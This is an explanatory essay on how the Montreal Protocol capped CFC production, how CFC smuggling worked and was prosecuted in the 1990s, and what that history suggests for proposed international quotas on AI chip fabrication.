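# CFC Smuggling and the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure as a Precedent for Enforcing a Quota on AI Chip Production

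## How the Montreal Protocol capped CFC production

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is an international treaty to protect the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed on it on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. It capped each country's production and net supply of certain chemicals, above all chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and later decisions lowered the cap to zero. Every state has since joined, and environmental lawyers commonly rate the Protocol as the most successful agreement in their field. But enforcement was imperfect. A black market in CFCs grew in the 1990s, Russia and four other countries announced in 1995 that they would miss the phase-out deadline, and secret production reappeared in the 2010s.

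This history is now relevant to AI policy because several groups of researchers propose limiting or monitoring the output of AI chip factories. Under the Protocol, governments capped production of a legal, widely used industrial product and then had to deal with the people and states that exceeded the cap.

### What CFCs were for

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that came into use as refrigerants around 1930. Earlier refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide were poisonous. CFCs are barely toxic, do not burn and cost little to make, and manufacturers soon also used them to propel the contents of spray cans, blow the bubbles in plastic foam and clean electronic parts. A product list that the Protocol's members adopted in 1991, reprinted in *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Annexes* (2019), includes aerosols, insulation boards, panels,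 pipe covers and the pre-polymers from which factories make foam.

CFCs were convenient because they are stable, but that stability also keeps them from breaking down in the lower atmosphere. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine, which destroys ozone.

By the 1980s, much of the value of CFCs came from the machines that depended on them. The owner of a car air conditioner built for CFC-12 could either refill it with CFC-12 or pay for a conversion. Millions of owners would still face that choice after production stopped, which is why smuggling later became profitable.

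### Why the treaty limited supply and left use alone

*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits both production and consumption. It defines "consumption" as production plus imports minus exports, which measures the new supply that enters a country in a year, whether or not anybody uses it. A garage that refills an air conditioner from a cylinder it bought two years ago is using CFCs, but it adds nothing to its country's consumption. A shop that imports a refrigerator already filled with CFCs also adds nothing, because the definition of a controlled substance excludes chemicals inside finished products.

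This design has strong practical advantages. Most of the CFCs that factories make will leak out, so limiting new supply eventually limits emissions, which is the aim stated in the treaty's preamble. Governments can also monitor chemical plants and ports far more easily than every refrigerator and spray can. Owners could keep their equipment until it wore out, which made the treaty cheaper for the public and presumably easier to sign.

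The Protocol needed limits on both production and consumption. A cap on production alone would have placed no obligation on a country without CFC plants, which could have kept importing CFCs. If only consumption had been capped, a producer could have expanded without limit for export.

### How the Protocol counts

CFCs differ in how much ozone they destroy, so the limits apply to weighted tonnes. Each substance has an ozone-depleting potential (ODP), a number that compares its effect, tonne for tonne, with that of CFC-11. The treaty's list of controlled substances, which the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes as UNEP's *Annex A*, gives CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114 a potential of 1.0, CFC-113 a potential of 0.8 and CFC-115 a potential of 0.6. Under the method in UNEP's *Article 3*, a government multiplies the tonnes of each substance by its potential and adds up the results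 for the group:

production = sum of (tonnes produced × ODP)

consumption = production + imports − exports, all in ODP tonnes

Take an invented country with these figures for 1986:

| Flow | Tonnes | ODP | ODP tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 produced | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| CFC-113 produced | 500 | 0.8 | 400 |
| CFC-115 imported | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| CFC-12 exported | 300 | 1.0 | 300 |

The country's production is 1,000 + 400 = 1,400 ODP tonnes. Its consumption is 1,400 + 60 − 300 = 1,160 ODP tonnes. When the treaty later requires a 75 per cent cut, the country may produce up to 350 ODP tonnes a year and consume up to 290.

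Because the limit covers the group as a whole, the country can choose which CFCs to cut. If it makes one tonne less of CFC-12, it can make about 1.7 tonnes more of CFC-115. It cannot swap CFCs for halons, the fire-extinguishing chemicals in the same annex, because halons form a separate group with its own limit. A country may also transfer part of its production limit to another country, provided that their combined output stays within their combined limits and both notify the treaty's secretariat.

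### Baselines and deadlines

The treaty sets its limits as percentages of a country's figures for a baseline year. For the five CFCs in Annex A, which were the commercially important ones, industrialised countries use their own figures for 1986. The baseline is 1989 for the other fully halogenated CFCs, which the parties (the states that have joined the Protocol, and the European Union) added later in Annex B. A country's production allowance was therefore proportional to what it made in the baseline year, so a country that made none received no allowance.

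The 1987 text of the treaty called for a 50 per cent cut in CFC production, according to NOAA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. In London in 1990 the Parties replaced this with a full phase-out, which the text published by UNEP sets for 1 January 2000 in industrialised countries. They also committed to review the schedule in 1992 with a view to going faster. In Copenhagen that November they moved the date forward to 1 January 1996, as UNEP's *Annex I* records. Industrialised countries now had just over three years to finish instead of seven. They included Russia and other successor states of the Soviet Union, whose economies were collapsing.

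Developing countries received a later timetable. To qualify under Article 5 of the treaty, a developing country had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms of the Annex A substances per person per year, which for a population of 50 million means less than 15,000 ODP tonnes. Such countries are "Article 5 Parties". The others, which follow the original timetable of Article 2, are "Article 2 Parties". The original concession was a delay of ten years, and the Parties later gave the Article 5 countries a schedule and a baseline of their own. The timetable for the five main CFCs in UNEP's *Annex A* runs as follows:

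| Step | Article 2 Parties | Article 5 Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze | 1 July 1989 | 1 July 1999 |
| 50 per cent cut | none | 1 January 2005 |
| 75 per cent cut | 1 January 1994 | none |
| 85 per cent cut | none | 1 January 2007 |
| Full phase-out | 1 January 1996 | 1 January 2010 |

For fourteen years, some countries could lawfully make and buy new CFCs for ordinary purposes while others could not, although the chemicals were identical.

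### The CFCs that stayed legal

After the 1996 phase-out, industrialised countries still had several lawful sources of CFCs. The largest permitted source was the basic domestic needs allowance. Article 5 Parties still needed CFCs but few had plants to make them, so the treaty let industrialised producers continue making a limited amount for them. Under the Copenhagen rules, this could reach 15 per cent of a country's 1986 production. The invented country above could therefore keep making 210 ODP tonnes a year, but it had to export all of it because its consumption limit was zero.

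The ceiling of 15 per cent of 1986 output was generous, and the Parties later tightened it. UNEP's *Article 2A* now bases each country's allowance on its average production for Article 5 Parties in 1995–97. The allowance fell to 80 per cent of that average in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005 and 15 per cent in 2007, and ended in 2010, when the Article 5 countries reached their own deadline.

The Parties can also exempt essential uses, and a country may then make or import the CFCs those uses require. The best-known case is the metered-dose inhaler for asthma, which used CFCs as a propellant until drug companies developed replacements.

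Three more sources follow from the treaty's definitions:

- Recycled material does not count as production. A technician may recover CFC-12 from a scrapped machine, clean it and sell it. It is chemically the same as new CFC-12, a fact that smugglers would exploit.
- Feedstock drops out of the count as well. If a factory uses up a CFC entirely in making another chemical, as happens with CFC-113 in the manufacture of some plastics, the government subtracts that amount from its production. Plants that make CFCs for this purpose can therefore keep running indefinitely.
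- Stockpiles fall outside the annual limits. A dealer who filled a warehouse in 1995 had added to that year's consumption, and nothing in the limit for 1996 prevented him from selling the contents.

Governments also subtract whatever they destroy with technologies that the Parties have approved. All these exceptions were sensible, but together they meant that a customs officer who found a cylinder of CFC-12 in 1997 could not tell from the contents whether it was legal, because that depended on when, where and for whom it was made.

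### Trade with outsiders, and money for members

If a cap binds only the countries that join a treaty, manufacturers have a reason to move to one that has not joined. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol addressed this by restricting trade with non-Parties. Parties had to ban imports of the Annex A substances from non-Parties from 1 January 1990, and exports to them from 1 January 1993. A ban on importing products that contained the substances, such as refrigerators and spray cans, followed. Parties also agreed to discourage the export of CFC-making technology to non-Parties, and to give no new subsidies or credits for exporting plants and equipment that would help non-Parties produce CFCs.

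The counting rules also discouraged exports to non-Parties. Since 1993, a country has not been allowed to subtract these exports when it calculates its consumption. If 100 of the invented country's 300 exported tonnes had gone to a non-Party, its consumption would have been 1,260 ODP tonnes instead of 1,160.

Article 4 allowed trade with a state that had not joined if a meeting of the Parties found that the state fully complied with the control measures and had submitted data to show it. The ban therefore penalised states for staying outside the limits. For a country that bought its CFCs abroad or hoped to sell refrigerators there, joining soon became more attractive than staying out. It is hard to say how much of the Protocol's universal membership this explains, because the Parties offered money at the same time.

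The money came through the Multilateral Fund, which the Parties created in 1990. Under UNEP's *Article 10*, only Article 5 Parties may draw on it, and the other Parties pay for it according to the United Nations scale of assessments. It covers the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, roughly the extra expense of doing without the controlled chemicals. According to the Multilateral Fund, its work includes closing factories, converting others to different technologies and training technicians and customs officers. A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries runs the fund.

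Developing countries had made this a condition. Article 5 states that their ability to comply will depend on the funding and the transfer of technology. If the support falls short, a developing country can notify the secretariat that it is unable to meet its obligations, and nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against it until the Parties have considered the matter. Russia and its neighbours had no such protection. The Protocol classed them as industrialised, so they could not draw on the Fund, and when they ran into difficulty the money came mainly from the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund.

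### What a fab quota would be

A fab is a factory that makes semiconductor chips, and an AI accelerator is a chip designed to train or run large AI models. A fab quota would be an international limit on how many AI accelerators each country or each fab may make in a given period. No such quota exists. Governments that wanted one would first have to decide what to count. A plain count of chips would treat weak and powerful accelerators alike, and producers would respond by making only powerful ones. Weighting each chip by its computing performance, as the Protocol weights each CFC by its ozone-depleting potential, would avoid that.

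The most detailed proposal is in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). The main chip-producing countries would define a "high-performance AI chip" by measures such as computing density, memory bandwidth or benchmark results, and then allocate production quotas to their own manufacturers under an international agreement. Chipmakers would need a licence to produce above set thresholds and would log every batch of wafers, the silicon discs on which they print chips. National regulators and international inspectors would check the logs against factory output and shipping records. A manufacturer that exceeded its quota could lose its licence or its access to chipmaking equipment. The proposal is modelled partly on the annual quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs and on OPEC's coordination of oil output.

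Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six would track chip production and three would inspect fabs, but only two would cap production. One is the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which Koopmanschap co-wrote. The other is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty's main limits are on training AI systems, and it would also track every new AI chip from fabrication until its installation in a monitored data centre.

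A related draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a provision similar to the Protocol's Article 4. Parties could sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to one another but not to outsiders, and access to chips would give other countries a reason to join. The draft's notes mention a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible.

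Two papers also discuss how inspectors would check a cap. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists on-site inspections to verify that a fab makes no more than a permitted number of chips, or makes only authorised designs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds cameras, interviews with employees and audits of inventory.

The political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. In September 2026, President Trump rejected even the AI industry's own proposal to slow the development of frontier models, saying that America must stay ahead of China (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). The executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might be impossible.

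If governments did agree on a fab quota, buyers would still want more chips than it allowed, and sooner or later a fab or a state would exceed its share, openly or in secret. The Protocol's members faced both problems with CFCs. For the comparison, we need to know which of their responses (trade restrictions, payments, public scrutiny, detection) brought output back under the cap, and whether those responses would still work for AI chips, when the state over its limit may be a great power that does not want to stop.

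## Why smuggling CFCs paid

After the phase-out, about 80 million American vehicles built before 1994 still had air conditioners that needed CFC-12. Converting one to a safer refrigerant cost up to $300, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice* in January 1997. By the end of 1995, only 5,000 of some 90 million cars had a replacement system, according to Sara Boroshok's article for the US Internal Revenue Service, *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994–1995*.

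Car owners had good reason to put off converting their air conditioners. If a leaking unit needs three pounds of CFC-12, the refrigerant costs $60 even at $20 a pound, the top of the black-market range. That is a fifth of the price of a conversion. Someone who expects to scrap the car in a few years will keep buying refills even if the price doubles. When demand responds this weakly to price, a cut in supply mostly makes the product more expensive.

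UNEP's *US Production of Group I CFCs* shows American output falling from 320,436 ODP tonnes in 1989 to 78,208 in 1994, 34,728 in 1995 and 676 in 1996. Users then had to rely on recycled material and on stockpiles, which Boroshok put at 90 to 150 million pounds. She saw no overall shortage, but manufacturers held 90 per cent of the stockpile and had committed it to large customers under long-term contracts. Smaller firms competed for the rest, at retail prices of $28 to $40 a pound. *Holes in the Ozone Treaty*, by the *Newsweek* journalist Sharon Begley, cites an official of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as saying that most of the smuggled CFCs ended up with businesses that recharge car air conditioners.

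CFC-12 was still cheap abroad. Developing countries could lawfully produce it until 2010, and Russia's plants were still running. China raised its CFC output from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996, according to *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), a history of the illegal trade by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a London-based campaign group. In January 1997 the Associated Press reported that CFCs cost less than $2 a pound in India or just across the border in Mexico, and $13 to $20 on the American black market.

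### The American excise tax

A US tax created part of this gap. From 1990, the government taxed ozone-depleting chemicals when a manufacturer or importer sold or used them. The tax per pound was a base rate multiplied by the chemical's ODP, which is 1 for CFC-12. The base rate was $1.67 in 1992 and $3.35 in 1993, as Boroshok showed in *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*. It then rose by a dollar a year to $5.35 in 1995. Under the U.S. Code's *Imposition of tax* (2020), it rose by 45 cents each year after that, to $5.80 in 1996 and $6.25 in 1997. Dealers paid each January's increase on the stocks they held for sale, so they could not avoid it by buying early.

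The tax made CFCs expensive enough for users to look for substitutes, and the quantity of ozone-depleting chemicals on which firms reported the main tax fell from 375 million pounds in 1993 to 135 million in 1995. But an importer who evaded the tax could sell at the taxed price and keep the difference. When the US Justice Department announced an early indictment in *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs* (1994), it blamed the black market on both tighter supply and the tax.

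Prices from September 1995 suggest that the tax was then by far the larger cause. A 30-pound cylinder cost $70 in Europe and $242 in the United States, according to a *New York Times* report that appeared in the Roanoke Times as *CFCs Exported Legally, but Smuggled In* (1995). The difference is $5.73 a pound. The excise tax was $5.35 a pound, and import duties brought the total to almost $6, so tax and duty account for practically the whole gap.

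By January 1997, the foreign price and the tax no longer accounted for the black-market price of CFCs. A pound bought abroad for $2 would have cost $8.25 with that year's tax, yet black-market buyers were paying at least $13. Most imports had been illegal for a year by then, and the extra $5 to $12 was presumably due to scarcity.

Leaving CFCs untaxed would not necessarily have prevented smuggling into the United States. Boroshok points out that limits on production raise the price with or without a tax, and that the tax diverts to the Treasury money that producers would otherwise have earned. On this view, smugglers would have found much the same price gap without the tax. The 1997 prices fit her argument well. The 1995 prices fit it less well because subtracting the tax leaves almost no gap, though smuggled CFCs may already have eased the shortage by then.

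### The profit on one container

Begley describes a Florida case in which each shipping container held 18 tons of CFCs. If these were short tons of 2,000 pounds, each container held 36,000 pounds, or 1,200 cylinders of 30 pounds each. *ODS Tracking* (Brack, Saunders and colleagues, 2006), a feasibility study for the Protocol's members, puts the usual load of a standard 20-foot container slightly lower, at about 1,100 such cylinders.

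The first column below uses cylinder prices from September 1995. The other two assume a purchase at $2 a pound and a sale at the bottom and top of the Associated Press's price range for January 1997.

| | September 1995 | January 1997, low price | January 1997, high price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price per pound | $2.33 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Resale price per pound | $8.07 | $13.00 | $20.00 |
| Purchase cost | $84,000 | $72,000 | $72,000 |
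| Resale value | $290,400 | $468,000 | $720,000 |
| Gross margin | $206,400 | $396,000 | $648,000 |
| Excise tax at that year's rate | $192,600 | $225,000 | $225,000 |

In 1995 the smuggler sold the container for more than three times its cost, and the unpaid tax of about $193,000 made up 93 per cent of the margin. At the high price of 1997, the container sold for ten times its cost.

These are gross margins, and the smuggler still had to pay for freight, false paperwork and middlemen, and probably had to offer buyers a discount. The top price also looks too high for a whole shipping container, since American officials valued the 1.5 million pounds they had seized at up to $18 million, or $12 a pound. But *HFC Smuggling* (Welch 2017), a law-review article, cites containers that cost $35 to produce and sold for more than $500 in the late 1990s. If these were 30-pound cylinders, the price was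 about $17 a pound.

### What would have deterred the smuggler

A smuggler who cares only about money will ship the container as long as the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Let p be the chance that the authorities catch the shipment. Smuggling pays while

(1 − p) × profit > p × (value of seized goods + penalty)

The value of the seized goods here is what the smuggler paid for them, because the first term already covers the lost profit. Solving for p gives the chance of capture at which the shipment stops being worthwhile:

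p = profit ÷ (profit + value of seized goods + penalty)

The penalty is the hardest term to estimate. In 1995 an American court sentenced one smuggler to 22 months in prison and a fine of $6,000, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth. If we count only the fine, the break-even seizure rate for containers like the 1995 one is 206,400 ÷ (206,400 + 84,000 + 6,000), or 70 per cent.

A heavier penalty lowers the threshold considerably. *The Hole in the Sky*, an article in E Magazine, mentions a defendant who faced prison and a fine of up to $250,000. We can also count prison as a monetary cost by assuming that the smuggler would have paid $1 million to avoid it. That figure is invented, and the true one would vary from person to person.

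| Penalty | Deterrent p, 1995 | Deterrent p, 1997 high price |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 fine | 70% | 89% |
| $250,000 fine | 38% | 67% |
| $6,000 fine and prison valued at $1 million | 16% | 38% |

The real chance of losing a shipment was far below most of these figures. US authorities seized 1.5 million pounds of CFCs between 1994 and January 1997, while officials estimated that at least 20 million pounds were smuggled in during 1996 alone. Even if nobody had smuggled anything in the previous two years, the authorities would have caught only 7 or 8 per cent. *How much CFC-12 is actually left?* (Mahoney 1999) summarises a later study for the EPA, which estimated illegal imports at 15 to 30 million pounds for 1994–95 and half that for 1996–97. Assuming an even flow within each period, the authorities seized between 4 and 8 per cent.

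At a risk of 8 per cent, a penalty of about $2.3 million would have been needed to deter the 1995 shipment, and about $7.4 million to deter the one that sold at $20 a pound. American law allowed penalties on this scale. Two dealers who pleaded guilty in September 1995 faced up to ten years in prison and fines of $8.8 million. But judging by the sentences courts imposed, a smuggler could reasonably expect much less.

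Seizure rates understate the smuggler's personal risk. The authorities never recovered the 209 containers in Begley's Florida case, but they convicted the woman who had smuggled them. Risk also grows with repetition. If each container has a 5 per cent chance of being seized, someone who sends twenty has a 64 per cent chance of losing at least one. That loss is easy to bear if the other nineteen have each brought in $200,000, unless it leads investigators to the sender. Prison was therefore probably a larger deterrent than seizure for a regular smuggler, and the simple formula accounts for it poorly.

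Governments could also have reduced the profit from smuggling. Without the tax element in the price, the 1995 margin would have fallen from $206,400 to $13,800, and a 13 per cent chance of seizure would have been enough to deter smuggling even with the $6,000 fine. Freight costs alone might have cancelled out the remaining margin. Removing the tax would have had much less effect by 1997, when most of the margin came from scarcity.

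### Low prices in Europe

The European Union ended most CFC production on 1 January 1995, a year before the United States, but still allowed people to use CFCs. The Independent, a British newspaper, reported that year that prices had stayed flat or risen only slowly, although the refrigeration trade had expected them to climb quickly as stocks ran down. In October 1996 Duncan Brack, a researcher at the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London, told a seminar that CFC-12 had become twelve times as expensive in the United States since the phase-out but only three to four times as expensive in Europe.

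Brack and others took the low European prices as evidence of smuggling. If legal supply shrinks while people keep running the same equipment, the price should rise, and if it does not, somebody is probably selling illegal CFCs. High prices in America and low ones in Europe could both be signs of a black market, because a high price attracts smugglers, whose goods then lower it. American dealers who paid the tax could not cut their prices very far to compete. According to Down To Earth, Brack claimed that illegal CFCs had become so plentiful in Australia and the Caribbean that nobody could sell legal ones at a genuine price.

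Low prices can also have innocent causes, such as large stocks, more recycling or a fast switch to substitutes. A fast switch is unlikely because the market for substitutes in Europe was slow to grow. Stocks and recycling are harder to rule out, and price data alone are not enough to distinguish their effects from those of smuggling.

European prices were not low everywhere. The Environmental Investigation Agency describes a German company that could buy CFC-12 in China for $2 a kilogram and sell it in the EU for $35, or about $16 a pound, by passing it off as recycled. These prices come from a 2008 documentary, and $35 is nearly seven times the per-kilogram price of the $70 cylinder of 1995. If the figure is right, a smuggler with convincing paperwork could earn as much in Europe as in America.

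### How large the black market was

Nobody measured the illegal trade directly, and published estimates for the same market differ by a factor of two or more. The highest global figures come from *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, by the European industry body EFCTC, and *Tracing suspicious shipments of ozone-depleting Substances*, a set of slides by the Environmental Investigation Agency. The table gives American figures in metric tonnes, converted from pounds or short tons.

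| Market and period | Tonnes a year | Method | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1994 | up to 20,000 | Ozone Action, a campaign group: shipping records and talks with distributors | Roanoke Times |
| US, 1994 | about 9,000 | Informal consensus among officials | Roanoke Times |
| US, 1994–95 | 3,400–6,800 | Study of supply and demand for the EPA | Mahoney |
| US, 1996 | at least 9,000 | Officials' estimate, no method given | Los Angeles Times |
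| EU, 1995 | 8,000 | Dehon Group, a refrigerant company: sales minus legal supply | Down To Earth |
| EU, 1996 | 6,500 | Same | Down To Earth |
| World, mid-1990s | up to 20,000 | Calculations by Brack | Brack and colleagues |
| World, mid-1990s | 30,000 | No method given | Down To Earth |
| World, mid- to late 1990s | 38,000–40,000 | No method given | EFCTC; *Tracing suspicious shipments* |

Ozone Action's estimate of 22,000 short tons is best read as an upper limit. When a cargo shipped to one country is missing from that country's figures, the cause may be careless paperwork rather than smuggling. Brack and colleagues give the same warning about later mismatches in Asian trade data. Ozone Action also had a reason to prefer high numbers because it was campaigning to end CFC production everywhere. It did, however, expect the illegal trade to fall to about 10,000 tons in 1995.

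The officials' figure for 1996 also needs caution, because they gave it while announcing a round of indictments. They put that year's total at 20 million pounds, but the EPA study later estimated 7.5 to 15 million pounds for 1996 and 1997 together. The study used data on stocks, recycling and demand, so it is probably the best American estimate, even though its upper figure is twice its lower one. E Magazine gives a figure of 6,367 tons of CFC-12 between 1994 and 1997. Such a precise number suggests a tally of shipments that investigators had traced, which would make it a minimum.

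Of the estimates for Europe, the Dehon Group's has the most transparent method. The company had about a third of the European CFC business, so it estimated total sales from its own and subtracted what dealers could have obtained legally. For 1995, it estimated sales of 14,000 tonnes, of which 5,000 could have come from stocks and 1,000 from recycling, leaving 8,000 tonnes of smuggled CFCs. For 1996, it estimated sales of 9,500 tonnes, with 2,000 from stocks and 1,000 from recycling, leaving 6,500. By these estimates, smuggling fell in volume but grew from 57 to 68 per cent of the market.

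The 1995 figure is the difference between two large estimates, so a small percentage error in either one produces a larger percentage error in the result. If Dehon misjudged total sales by 10 per cent, the figure could be from 6,600 to 9,400 tonnes. The estimate of stocks is a bigger worry, since dealers had no obvious reason to tell a competitor what was in their warehouses. An extra 2,000 tonnes there would cut the illegal share by a quarter. The Environmental Investigation Agency set up a dummy company, invited offers, and arrived at a similar range of 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Many Nations Circumventing Ban on CFCs, Environmental Group Says*. In a later history, the agency also cites industry analysts who put the European black market at 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes.

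Of the global figures, 20,000 tonnes has the best support. *Unfinished Business*, a 2001 report by Clark and Newman for the Environmental Investigation Agency, puts it at just over 12 per cent of world production, which matches the 160,433 tonnes of CFCs that countries reported producing in 1997. It also fits the regional estimates. Dehon's 8,000 tonnes and the EPA study's range add up to 11,000 to 15,000 tonnes a year for the EU and the United States, which leaves some room for other markets.

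The figure of 40,000 tonnes is much harder to support. In its source, the figure is given as 20 per cent of total trade, which implies a total of 200,000 tonnes, but countries reported exporting only about 89,000 tonnes in 1997. The percentage makes sense only if "trade" includes sales within each country, and probably only for a year earlier in the decade. The regional estimates reach 40,000 tonnes only if we add Ozone Action's highest estimate for the United States to the top of the industry range for Europe.

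Even 40,000 tonnes would have been less than 4 per cent of world CFC consumption in the late 1980s, which Welch puts at roughly 1.1 million tonnes. The black market was large compared with the legal supply that remained in the 1990s, but it equalled only a small fraction of the production that the Protocol had ended.

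## How CFCs were smuggled and prosecuted

Most smuggled CFCs entered the United States and Europe through ordinary ports, with papers that looked legal. By 1996, industrialised countries had closed their markets to newly made CFCs. But they still admitted recycled CFCs and new CFCs in transit to developing countries, as Molly O'Meara explains in *Europe's illegal trade in ozone-altering substances*. So smugglers claimed to be shipping one or the other. If neither claim would work, they labelled the cylinders as a different chemical or hid them.

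### Cargo in transit

Goods that only pass through a country do not normally count as imports. American customs allowed CFCs bound for developing countries to stay untaxed in a port or warehouse, as long as the shipper then sent them on. Customs relied largely on the shipper's own paperwork as proof that they had left.

*Customs Agents Crack Down On Freon Vendors* (Chatterjee, 1997) gives an Ozone Action investigator's account of the usual smuggling route (Freon is a trade name for CFC-12). Smugglers bought cylinders in China, India or Russia and shipped them through Britain and the United States, supposedly to Latin America or the Caribbean. According to the shipping papers, the cylinders would go by train from Miami to New York and leave the country by ship, but many containers went to warehouses in Miami instead.

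In the Florida case, Irma Henneberg, the manager of a shipping company, filed 34 false documents to make it look as if 209 containers of CFCs, holding about 3,400 tonnes in total, had left the country. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that she was sentenced to five years in prison. That figure is probably rounded, since the longest sentence for CFC smuggling that the Justice Department had recorded by February 1998 was 57 months.

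EPA's *Rockland Man Indicted For Illegal Importation Of Freon* (1999) describes a shipment of 1,200 full cylinders from Russia that reached Houston in June 1995 and went on to a warehouse in Brownsville, on the Mexican border. Prosecutors alleged that the importer bought 1,170 empty cylinders there, sent the empties towards Mexico with the export papers, and trucked the full ones to a car body shop in New York. Such a swap could work only if border officers counted the cylinders without weighing them. Customs agents seized the empties and the false papers, and a second shipment of 1,200 cylinders was sent back.

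### New CFCs sold as recycled

The Protocol does not count recycled CFCs as production, and in January 1994 the United States stopped applying its import quota to them. Both rules were meant to encourage recycling, but they also gave anyone with new CFCs a reason to call them used. Doing so could also save tax. Welch notes that Congress had exempted recycled CFCs from the excise tax, but only if they were recovered inside the United States. An appeals court confirmed that limit in 2002 in a case about imports from China.

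Purity was a customs officer's best clue to whether CFCs were new or used, because used refrigerant picks up contaminants, but smugglers learned to fake the contamination too. In 1997, one Chinese trader offered the Environmental Investigation Agency's front company CFCs at $2 a kilogram with false recycling certificates. Another, which quoted $2.45, said some clients asked it to lower the purity so they could get an import licence.

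Licensing authorities could have been more sceptical about quantities. In 1995, the European Commission licensed a British-based company to import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia. Russia was still making new CFCs and offered no incentive to recover old ones, so it is hard to see where 2,000 tonnes of used CFCs would have come from. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, the cargo went to Britain under a customs scheme for goods to be processed and re-exported. The stated destinations were again in Latin America and the Caribbean, but the CFCs ended up in the United States.

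Even official statistics showed more CFCs entering Britain than permits allowed. In September 1995, *Customs inquiry into secret trade in CFCs* (Schoon, 1995) reported that the Commission had allowed 500 tonnes of Russian CFCs into Britain for the year, while trade figures showed 3,800 tonnes arriving in the first six months. If the 2,000-tonne licence came on top of the 500, recorded imports still exceeded the full year's permits by half. Makers of CFC substitutes, who were losing sales, alerted the government.

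In 2003, a trader in Singapore told undercover investigators that smugglers had brought new CFCs into South Africa and put them briefly into refrigeration equipment at mines before selling them to the United States as recycled. American authorities then stopped licensing such imports from South Africa.

### False labels and mixed containers

A third group of smugglers declared their CFCs as a different chemical, usually HCFC-22, a refrigerant that remained legal because it does much less damage to ozone. CFCs are odourless and travel in the same kinds of cylinder as other industrial gases, so an officer without testing equipment has to trust the label. The head of one Chinese exporter told the Environmental Investigation Agency in 1998 that many customers asked for HCFC-22 labels on CFC-12. Another company said it had been sending an Italian buyer about six containers a year since 1995.

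Smugglers could also stack a layer of real HCFC-22 behind the container doors, with the CFCs further in. An officer who tested the nearest cylinder would find the HCFC-22 listed on the shipping papers. Finding the CFCs meant unloading the container, which few ports could do routinely. Some smugglers wrapped the cylinders tightly or packed them without pallets to slow unloading further.

Welch describes a variation called triangulation. The smuggler sent a container to a developing country that made CFCs, filled it there with CFCs under another product's name, and shipped it back to the United States.

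### Small loads across the border

Smugglers bringing CFCs from Mexico often needed no cover story, because Mexico could lawfully make CFCs until 2010 and inspectors could search only some of the vehicles that crossed the border. The Department of Justice's *Nationwide Enforcement Initiative Continues to Snare Smugglers of Banned Chemicals* (1998) describes one defendant who brought 240 pounds of CFC-12 (eight ordinary cylinders) into Arizona and another who carried 120 pounds from Canada.

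At January 1997 prices, the Arizona load would have cost about $480 and sold for $3,120 to $4,800. That is a good profit for one trip, but loads of that size are a very inefficient way to supply a national market. Moving the contents of Henneberg's 209 containers this way would take more than 31,000 trips.

Larger consignments crossed the same border. Prosecutors in Houston charged a forwarding company and two men with bringing in 1,200 cylinders of Russian CFC-12 through Mexico, and the defendants later pleaded guilty. The Los Angeles Times reported that drug traffickers used some of the same routes, and that officials suspected Russian organised crime was involved in some operations in Texas and California.

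### Operation Cool Breeze

The American response began in Miami as a customs investigation called Operation Cool Breeze. O'Meara says the task force began in 1994, while the Environmental Investigation Agency says 1995. The dates probably differ because the task force grew in stages. A nationwide initiative followed in November 1995. It brought together the Customs Service, the EPA, the FBI, the Justice Department and the Internal Revenue Service, which pursued the unpaid tax.

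The mix of agencies helped because a smuggler had to deceive several of them at once. Customs had the shipping papers, the EPA knew which companies held import allowances, and the Internal Revenue Service knew who had paid the excise tax. By comparing these records, investigators could build a case long after the refrigerant had been sold.

The Justice Department announced the first indictment for CFC smuggling under the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, on 18 January 1995. (The release is dated 1994, but its serial number, 95-030, shows that the year is a misprint.) A Miami grand jury had charged two people with smuggling 100 tons. The first successful prosecution came that July, when Adi Dara Dubash pleaded guilty to illegally importing CFCs. Welch gives the amount as 8,400 containers, which must have been cylinders. At 30 pounds each, they would make 126 tons.

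The biggest penalties fell on Refrigeration U.S.A., a Florida distributor, and its president, Roland Wood. In September 1996, the Department of Justice described the indictment as the largest environmental excise tax case ever. It accused the company and three people of importing over 4,000 tons of CFC-12, more than the law allowed them, and evading more than $22 million in tax. They allegedly gave the EPA false bills of lading, which record a ship's cargo and destination. Wood bought the gas in Europe and paid through accounts in fictitious names, according to *Massive Fine for Ante-Ozone Smuggler* (1997), a bulletin on Ceefax, the BBC's text news service.

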